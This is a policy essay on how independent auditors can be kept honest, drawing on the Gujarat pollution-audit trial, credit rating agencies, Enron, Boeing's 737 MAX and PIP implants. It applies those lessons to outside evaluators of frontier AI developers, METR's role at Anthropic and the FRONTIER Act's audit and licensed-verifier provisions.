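Officials can enforce a rule fairly only if they know what each company is doing, and they often rely on private auditors to find out. The FRONTIER Act would make large AI developers hire such an auditor every year. Audited companies usually hire their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly.

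Laws often treat independence as the absence of other ties, for example by barring auditors from owning shares in a client. An auditor can obey such a law and still depend on the client for next year's fee. Five questions give a better idea of how free an auditor is to report bad news:

1. Who chooses the auditor? A company that chooses can look for a lenient one.
2. Who pays? An auditor has a reason to please whoever can withhold the fee.
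3. Who sees the report? A warning that only the client reads is no use to a regulator.
4. Who checks the auditor's work? Without checks, an auditor can skip the tests and invent the results.
5. Who can punish a bad audit? An auditor has little to fear from a check that has no consequences.

### What a lenient report is worth

Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem at a client whose future business is worth $40 million to the auditor. If the auditor reports the problem, there is a 50 percent chance that the client will leave, so reporting it has an expected cost of $20 million. If the auditor leaves the problem out, there is a 5 percent chance that somebody will discover the omission, and fines, lawsuits and lost clients would then cost the auditor $200 million. Leaving it out therefore has an expected cost of only $10 million, so an auditor that cares only about money will do that.

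A regulator can change this by taking the choice of auditor away from the client or by making exposure more likely. The table assumes that random checks raise the chance of exposure from 5 to 20 percent.

| Arrangement | Expected cost of an honest report | Expected cost of a lenient report |
|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor, no random checks | $20 million | $10 million |
| Client chooses the auditor, random checks | $20 million | $40 million |
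| Regulator assigns the auditor, no random checks | $0 | $10 million |
| Regulator assigns the auditor, random checks | $0 | $40 million |

Either change gives auditors more reason to be honest, but assignment alone leaves room for bribery. An assigned auditor loses nothing by being honest, yet it would still profit from lying if a client secretly paid it more than $10 million. Random checks raise the necessary bribe to $40 million, which fewer clients would pay.

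If the client still chooses the auditor, honesty costs the auditor less than leniency once the chance of exposure passes 10 percent. A regulator could instead leave the chance of exposure at 5 percent and raise the penalty above $400 million, but this works only if the auditor has that much to lose. A firm worth $100 million can lose no more than that, so leniency costs it an expected $5 million however large the official fine.

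### A randomised trial in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested a reform of this kind with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the environmental regulator of a heavily industrial state in western India. The state's High Court had introduced private environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons of the year, measured its pollution and sent a report to the plant and the board.

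The system had some safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, were not allowed to audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants hired and paid their own auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees ($800). Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

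The trial covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new audit rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| Question | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays? | The plant, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900) in the first year |
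| Who sees the report? | The plant and the board | The plant and the board |
| Who checks the work? | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20 percent of the readings in unannounced visits |
| Who can punish a bad audit? | The board, by withdrawing the auditor's certificate | The board, in the same way; in the second year, inaccurate auditors also earn less |

In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

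To learn how honest auditors were under the old rules, the researchers also had the colleges test plants where those rules applied, without telling the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 percent of them above it. Auditors had placed 73 percent of the plants just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, but only 19 percent were really there. A reading just below the limit keeps a plant out of trouble and looks less suspicious than a very low one. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit.

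Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a plant in violation as compliant. They still misreported some plants, placing 39 percent just below the particle limit when only 14 percent belonged there. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year also reported more violations at plants under the new rules. These firms already knew how to measure pollution correctly, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

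About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the team belongs, reports a 28 percent reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance.

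Better audits hardly changed the proportion of readings within the legal limits, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and often remained above the limit. The board's penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70 percent of cases when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

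The size of the average reduction also depends on extremely high readings at a few plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1 percent of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think the high readings are real, because those plants had broken the rules before.

### Which of the changes worked

Every plant under the new rules got the whole package of changes, so the trial can show the effect of the package but not of any single change. Testing each change separately would have needed many more plants.

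The accuracy bonus has the strongest evidence of any single part of the new rules. Reported pollution at plants under those rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Plants under the old rules showed no such jump. But something else could have changed at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the random comparison.

The repeat measurements may also have mattered, because auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules when the colleges had recently checked one of their clients among those plants. The trial gives less support to the idea that higher pay alone made auditors honest. Firms that worked under both sets of rules had the extra income whichever rules applied, yet they reported differently under each.

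Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings. If plants chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements would be tempted to make them up. This reasoning is plausible and matches the arithmetic of the example above, but the trial did not test it.

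The team tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though both figures rest on strong assumptions. The trial lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors in a longer one. Frequent random assignment would be wasteful in some industries, because an auditor needs time to understand a complicated client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that financial auditors, for example, could stay with an assigned client for several years.

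Gujarat adopted much of the package. The board approved random allocation, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the trial. J-PAL reports that software now assigns the auditors, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits a plant. Plants pay for the audits again, but at a fixed price.

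India's national government followed in August 2025, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules for environmental auditors. The rules require random assignment, but another clause lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company) among an auditor's duties. They leave fees to later guidelines and require auditors to keep what they learn confidential. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* notes that nobody has to publish the reports. Local residents therefore can't compare an auditor's findings with what comes out of the factory.

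Indian rules make a government official's report final when it conflicts with an auditor's. That makes sense only if officials know more than auditors do, and in Gujarat they often didn't. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants by adding random visits. The plants became only slightly more compliant. Officials had already been visiting the plants they thought dirtiest as often as ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have, but the officials' information about pollution was still poor.

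Random selection works better for choosing auditors than for choosing which plants to inspect. A client can't shop for a lenient auditor if its auditor is assigned at random. Inspecting plants at random wastes many visits because it ignores what is already known about them, although officials who can choose which plants to visit can also skip the ones they favour.

### When clients can choose among rivals

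Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrowers themselves usually pay for the ratings. Borrowers want high ratings, which let them borrow more cheaply, while investors want accurate ones. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Borrowers paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

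Because Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit rating, regulators and legislators long hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested this using the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In a typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn could therefore compare how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed in industries where the two agencies faced more or less competition.

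The quality of ratings fell where Fitch gained market share. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings corresponded less closely to the interest that bonds paid. S&P's ratings also became poorer predictors of default. In one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

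Competition might not have caused the decline, because Fitch could have grown fastest in industries where default was already hard to predict. Becker and Milbourn tested this by predicting defaults from companies' accounts, and found that these predictions were no less accurate where Fitch was strong. Fitch's growth also had no clear link to industry profits or demand for debt. These results make it more likely that competition caused the decline, but they don't prove it.

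Competition could do harm by making a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects large profits for many years has a lot to lose from a scandal. If new rivals halve those profits, the loss in the worked example falls from $200 million to $100 million, and the expected cost of leniency falls from $10 million to $5 million. Disappointed clients can also switch to a rival. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that some issuers gave their business to whichever agency demanded the least extra protection for investors in return for a top rating.

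Competition may have a different effect in other markets. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that competition weakened the tendency to inflate ratings of government debt to win market share. The corporate evidence is still a reason not to license more auditors as a cure for leniency while clients choose their own auditors. If a regulator or investors chose them, auditors could compete on accuracy instead.

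### Inspecting the auditors

A valuable reputation did not keep Arthur Andersen honest. Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had audited companies since 1913. It approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in December 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as the investigation into Enron progressed, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost nearly all its clients and staff.

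Andersen had far more to lose than one client's fees. But the partners who handled Enron's account could gain from keeping it, while the whole firm would share the damage from a failure. The risk of the firm collapsing can be too remote to influence the people who write a particular report.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a non-profit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. According to Duflo and colleagues, the board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The act also limited the other services that auditors could sell to clients they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, also wanted Congress to make companies change auditors periodically, but Congress declined. American companies still choose and pay their auditors,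 but the board now checks the auditors' work and can punish them.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects a sample of each large firm's audits. KPMG, one of those firms, hired people from the board, obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and revised some of its files before the inspectors saw them. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the Securities and Exchange Commission $50 million over this and over cheating on internal training exams. The scandal shows that a large auditor feared bad inspection results, but it doesn't show how much inspections improve ordinary audits. It also shows that a regulator must keep secret which audits it will inspect, which is harder when its staff can move to the firms they inspect.

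### Where a warning goes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of certifying new aircraft to manufacturers such as Boeing, under a programme that Congress required, as Good Morning America explains. Some Boeing employees act as the agency's authorised representatives while Boeing continues to pay them.

The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after false readings from a sensor. Business Jet Traveler reports that an authorised representative had raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about repeated activation of the software. The representative did not pass the concerns on to the FAA, and Boeing did not fix the design adequately.

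People inside the checking system thus knew of the danger before the aircraft carried passengers, but the information didn't reach the agency that could have refused approval. Anyone who checks a company on the government's behalf should have to report safety concerns directly to the government and be protected from dismissal for doing so. A representative who must first persuade an employer to pass on a warning is in an even weaker position than Gujarat's old auditors, whose reports went to the regulator.

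A direct report would not have guaranteed a safe aircraft, because the FAA failed too. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and secrecy, but also "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), the report also found that FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing".

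That finding is better evidence of capture than a company's motive alone, because it describes what the company did and that officials gave way. It also shows the limits of replacing private auditors with public ones. The FAA's experts reported their conclusions to the right people, but their managers could overrule them. Requiring managers to record their reasons for overruling an expert would at least let an outside investigator find such decisions before an accident.

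Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the agency's regulations. The committee took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate. Even an honest auditor who checks only whether a company has followed the rules will approve a dangerous product if the rules don't cover the danger.

### What the auditor looks at

European medical-device law relied on private certifiers, which manufacturers chose and paid. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind, and sold them to hundreds of thousands of women. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected.

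PIP could therefore prepare for each visit. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In 2017 the European Court of Justice held that the law then in force did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits, examine devices or inspect business records. Certifiers had to investigate further only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements.

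The certifier's dependence on its client may have made it less curious, but the facts don't prove that. PIP deceived its certifier, and even an auditor with no financial tie to the company might have missed the fraud if it had relied on documents PIP prepared. The case is better evidence for giving auditors the power and the duty to arrive unannounced and test the product itself, as Gujarat's engineering colleges did when they took their own samples.

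Public inspectors also took years to catch PIP. French officials discovered the industrial silicone only in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. The European Union now requires certifiers of higher-risk devices to make at least one unannounced visit every five years. Under that rule, PIP would have had at least about two unannounced visits in the decade when TÜV Rheinland made eight announced ones.

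## Independent auditors for AI developers

In October 2026 Anthropic began letting outside evaluators work in its offices and use its internal systems. The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to hire an auditor. These schemes and their alternatives differ on the five questions about an auditor's independence.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who pays? | Who sees the findings? | Who checks the work? | Who can punish bad work? |
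|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free model use from developers | Anthropic, then the public, after redactions | No official body | Anthropic, by ending access |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with limited rights to publish | No official body | Anthropic, by ending the contract |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | The developer | The developer, then government and the public | No official body | Nobody, under the audit section |
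| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | Probably the developer | Government and the developer together, then the public | The Under Secretary, who can order a repeat | The Under Secretary, by revoking the licence |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | The government | Agency managers and Congress | Agency managers |
| Self-regulatory organisation | The organisation | Its members, through fees | The organisation and its federal supervisor | The federal supervisor | The federal supervisor |

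The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is weaker than Illinois's coming audit law. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company that chose a lenient evaluator would not break any law.

When the government does the testing, the developer neither chooses nor pays the tester. This doesn't guarantee independence, because a company can put pressure on an agency's managers, as congressional investigators found Boeing had done at the FAA. The testers also need the power to act on what they find, which the proposal examined by the Institute for Security and Technology didn't give them.

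Another model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms must join. It inspects them, can fine or expel them, and gets most of its income from their fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI version would stop developers from choosing a lenient examiner, because there would be only one. But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whereas only five to ten American companies build frontier models. Two or three of those companies could supply most of the AI body's income and much of its expertise.

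### Evaluators invited by the developer

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes METR's arrangement with Anthropic. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted information.

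Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, and other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights to the second and much deeper access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

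Evaluators have to negotiate these terms with the company they will evaluate. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, works with Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the work and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. One contract is a small part of Accenture's income, so the firm could lose it without much harm. The people who run the contract may have more to lose, as did the Arthur Andersen partners who handled Enron.

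In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Those inspectors work for the federal nuclear regulator, so a plant's owner can't dismiss them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. The terms Anthropic announced a month later partly address this criticism by giving METR a stated right to publish, but Anthropic could end that right.

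METR has shown some willingness to disclose its dealings with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of an Anthropic risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences so readers could see how its opinion had changed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was more tightly constrained. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions. Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on METR's judgement, so its independence matters more.

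### The charge against METR

Two days after Amodei suggested METR as an embedded evaluator, the writer Kevin Bass (2026) claimed in a post on X that METR depended on Anthropic's success. According to Bass, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz put Anthropic shares, now worth more than $7 billion, into Good Ventures Foundation, which provides most of the money for the network of groups around METR. Bass concluded that METR could not risk damaging Anthropic, and described it as on the company's payroll.

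Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* collects the evidence and the replies but does not verify the claim. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into an unnamed non-profit vehicle in early 2025. It put the donated stake at up to 0.8 percent of the company, or up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

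Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. A commenter answered that one of the organisation's co-founders, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR relies mainly on donations and announced in August that it had raised $71 million in six months. METR says it takes no money from the AI companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta give it access to their models and large amounts of free use. Its funders include the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts, along with organisations linked to effective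 altruism, a philanthropic movement that has paid for much of the research on AI risk.

If METR's account is right, the payroll claim is wrong. A narrower charge is harder to dismiss, that a foundation with a large holding in Anthropic has a financial interest in mild findings, even if it gives all its money to charity. If a METR report lowered Anthropic's value by 1 percent, a $7.7 billion holding would lose $77 million, which is more than METR raised in six months. But the size of the holding doesn't show how much of METR's income comes from that foundation, or that METR has softened a finding or fears losing a grant over one.

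Personal ties may matter as much as money. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works in Constellation, a research centre it shares with some of those employees. Infobae adds that some METR staff used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated somebody at the audited company would generally have a conflict of interest.

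### What a fair conflict rule would require

METR's critics want stricter rules than the field now has. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that requires evaluators to adopt and publish a conflict-of-interest policy.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the non-profit evaluator received 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and Transluce took no revenue from the companies themselves. METR's policy would have required Transluce to refuse the donations. Disclosure lets readers treat Transluce's findings about Anthropic with more caution, but Transluce still depends on the money.

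*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in the AEF-1 standard. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a developer's competitor but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. An evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluator. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

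Excluding everyone with a tie to the industry would rule out most of the people who know how to do the work. Anti-corruption agencies on small islands have a similar problem, since an investigator may have gone to school with a witness. Devpolicy Blog's *When everyone knows everyone* (2026), which draws on experience of setting up Tonga's anti-corruption agency, recommends the approach in OECD guidance, which is to identify, disclose, assess and manage each tie instead of excluding people automatically.

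Such a rule for AI evaluators could be strict about ties that offer personal gain and more flexible about familiarity. Nobody should evaluate a developer while holding its shares or considering a job offer from it, or while a spouse or sibling owns a large stake. Former employees could take part after a waiting period, but could not assess systems they helped build. If an evaluator had friends at the company, a colleague without such ties could review the evaluator's conclusions.

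Donors need a separate rule, because an organisation can't recuse itself from its own income. Evaluators could disclose their large donors' holdings in AI companies. A rule could also cap the share of an evaluator's income that comes from people or foundations with a stake in the company it is evaluating. Based on its 2025 income, a 10 percent cap would have barred Transluce from evaluating Anthropic but not OpenAI. METR would have to show how much of its money came from foundations that own Anthropic shares, which would settle much of its dispute with Bass.

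None of these rules would remove evaluators' fear of losing access. A developer may not invite back an evaluator that publishes a harsh report, and Bak-Coleman lists this among the problems that AEF-1 can't address. A law can make developers admit an evaluator, but the fear remains if they can choose a different one next year.

### The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit

Section 4(c) of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to check whether it has followed its own published safety framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the staff, systems and unredacted records it reasonably needs. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises.

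These provisions prevent the crudest forms of influence, but the developer can still choose its auditor, negotiate the fee and hire a different auditor the following year. The ban on financial interests probably wouldn't cover donations to the auditor from the developer's employees, or grants from a foundation that owns shares in the developer, because the auditor itself would own none.

The auditor must sign its report and describe any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it. But the auditor doesn't need a licence, and section 4 has no provision for repeating the audit or penalising a careless auditor.

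The audit also has a narrow scope. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. The auditor can establish that the developer ran the test and followed its own rules about the result, but doesn't have to judge whether the test was hard enough to detect the danger. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for the frameworks, but these could prove inadequate, as the FAA's did for the 737 MAX.

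### Licensed verifiers

Under section 5, an IVO must judge whether a very large developer's framework, governance, monitoring and responses to risk are adequate, including for models the developer uses only internally. The section has no express rule on payment, but a developer that retains an IVO would normally pay it.

The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least once every six months, and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommendations, and the IVO has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must file another report within seven days. If it finds a failure that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

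Direct reporting addresses the weakness in Boeing's certification, where a warning never left the company. The duty to refer also makes bad news easier to deliver, because the IVO can tell its client that referral is mandatory.

The standard for adequate mitigation is much less clear. The act requires enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model should bring benefits of $100 billion and could cause a catastrophe that would cost $5 trillion. The model passes if the probability of the catastrophe is 1 percent, which makes the expected loss $50 billion, but fails if it is 3 percent, which makes the expected loss $150 billion. Nobody can estimate such a probability accurately enough to tell 1 percent from 3 percent. An IVO that wanted to keep its client could choose the lower figure,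 and a regulator would struggle to prove it wrong.

To get a licence, an applicant must submit a plan that describes its tests, how it will keep them up to date, its subcontractors and the qualifications of its staff. It must also demonstrate its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and make IVOs report their sources of funding, so these rules could reach the indirect ties that section 4(c) probably misses. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence after finding any of the following:

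1. The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
2. The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
3. A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
4. Models that it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk.
5. New technology makes its methods obsolete.
6. It fails to meet its obligations under section 5.

An IVO can keep its licence after a model it verified fails if it had already identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and the model failed because the developer refused to make them. This gives IVOs a strong reason to record every problem they find. Revocation is especially important because the act makes licensed IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes.

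Officials may hesitate to use such a severe penalty. If only three firms held licences, closing one could leave a developer without a verifier. The Under Secretary can write rules that require corrective action instead, which would help with minor failings, but an official who makes any of the six findings must impose the penalty. An official who wanted to keep a verifier open would therefore have a reason not to make the finding.

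A shortage of IVOs could even keep section 5 from taking effect. Developers must retain an IVO within a year of the date when the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client, so if no applicant qualifies, that year never starts. A company that wanted to avoid outside judgement could press for licensing conditions that nobody can meet, and it could do this respectably by calling for very strict independence rules.

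Section 7 would require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's investigative office, to report to Congress every year on how many IVOs hold licences, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out, and how independent they are of the AI industry. The report would also have to recommend changes to protect their independence. It would not have to assess whether the verifiers' judgements were correct, and the Comptroller General would have no power over their licences.

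### Regulatory markets and how to reward a verifier

The idea of licensed verifiers comes from a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. In their "regulatory markets for AI", a government would set the results that companies must achieve and license private regulators to make sure they do. Every company would have to hire one of these regulators. Competition for clients would give the regulators a reason to develop better and cheaper methods.

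*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers could opt in to yearly audits by a licensed private body in return for protection from some lawsuits. Ball wants several of these bodies, partly because he expects a single regulator's rules to become more complex and expensive over time. To discourage leniency, a government commission would audit the private bodies periodically and could close one that ignored its clients' breaches.

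A private regulator may still find it more profitable to do very little. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government could pay such a regulator to be careful. The regulator moves first, choosing whether to invest in good tools and staff at a cost of 1. If it invests nothing, it catches no unsafe companies. In the paper's main example, investing gives it a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company.

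Two AI companies then race to build a new capability. They can see how much the regulator has invested before they decide whether to take precautions. An unsafe company works faster, but it risks a disaster and has to slow down if the regulator catches it. Each company is always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when the regulator is careful.

The government can pay the regulator a bounty for catching an unsafe company. Alternatively, it can use what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, which pays the regulator in every case but takes the money back if it misses an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, the regulator earns the following, after subtracting the cost of any investment:

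| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant incentive, careful regulator | Vigilant incentive, careless regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a careless regulator always does better than a careful one. Raising the bounty to 2 would give a careful regulator a payoff of 0.2 if companies were always unsafe. But companies that noticed the regulator's investment would behave safely, so it would catch nobody and lose 1. It would then stop investing, and the companies could go back to taking risks.

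The vigilant incentive changes the last row of the table. A careful regulator earns 0.2 for deterring unsafe behaviour, while a careless one loses its payment because the companies take risks it misses.

Bova and colleagues calculated the long-run behaviour of 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. With bounties, the regulators stopped investing and the companies behaved as if there were no regulation. With vigilant incentives, many but not all regulators invested. Once companies behaved safely whatever the regulator did, a regulator could stop investing and still collect a payoff of 1.2, and unsafe behaviour could then return.

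In the model, more careful regulation slowed companies that society would have preferred to let work fast when the risk of disaster was low and speed brought large benefits. A government regulator deterred more unsafe companies than the private market did with the same ability to catch them, but it also caused more unnecessary delay.

The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules resemble the vigilant incentive, since an IVO keeps its business unless officials find that it missed a failure. The comparison depends on officials being able to detect missed failures. In the table, the government always discovers what a careless regulator missed. If it does so only with probability d, careful work pays better only when the payment is more than 1/d times the cost of that work. The payment must exceed twice the cost if the probability is 50 percent, and twenty times the cost if it is 5 percent. Bova and colleagues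 therefore recommend that governments keep a strong ability of their own to monitor AI companies.

The model's payoffs also leave out the developer's power to reward leniency, although Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators that are likely to give them a favourable verdict. They discuss capture without modelling it, and suggest that a company would find it harder to collude with many regulators than with one. That is reasonable if somebody else assigns each company its regulator, but a company that can choose its own needs to find only one that is lenient.

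### Keeping competing verifiers honest

Credit ratings became less accurate where a third agency took business from the two largest. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) for AI would have even fewer clients than rating agencies do, and each additional IVO would divide those clients among more firms. An IVO with five equal clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left, and a new IVO might have only one client and lose all of it.

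Thorough evaluation is also expensive. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* (Chen, Rabanser and colleagues) reports that testing several AI agents on the ExploitBench benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, not counting engineers' time. Agents also generate more records than people can read. After the attack on Hugging Face, evaluators used other AI agents to search the records for harmful actions, and acknowledged that this method also had biases. A verifier that competed on price would be tempted to run fewer tests, and its client might not object.

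Random assignment would stop the developer from choosing its IVO. The Under Secretary could exclude any IVO with a conflict of interest and pick one of the rest at random, at a fee fixed in advance. If four IVOs held licences and two employed recent staff of the developer, the Under Secretary would pick between the other two. The pool would be small, but the developer still couldn't reward or punish the IVO selected. Each assignment could last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for financial auditors. Section 5 requires the developer to retain the IVO, so Congress would probably have to amend it.

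Developers could pay verifiers through a common fund. The act already makes large developers pay fees to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could add the cost of verification to those fees. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government funding. A common fund would help much less if each developer could still choose its verifier.

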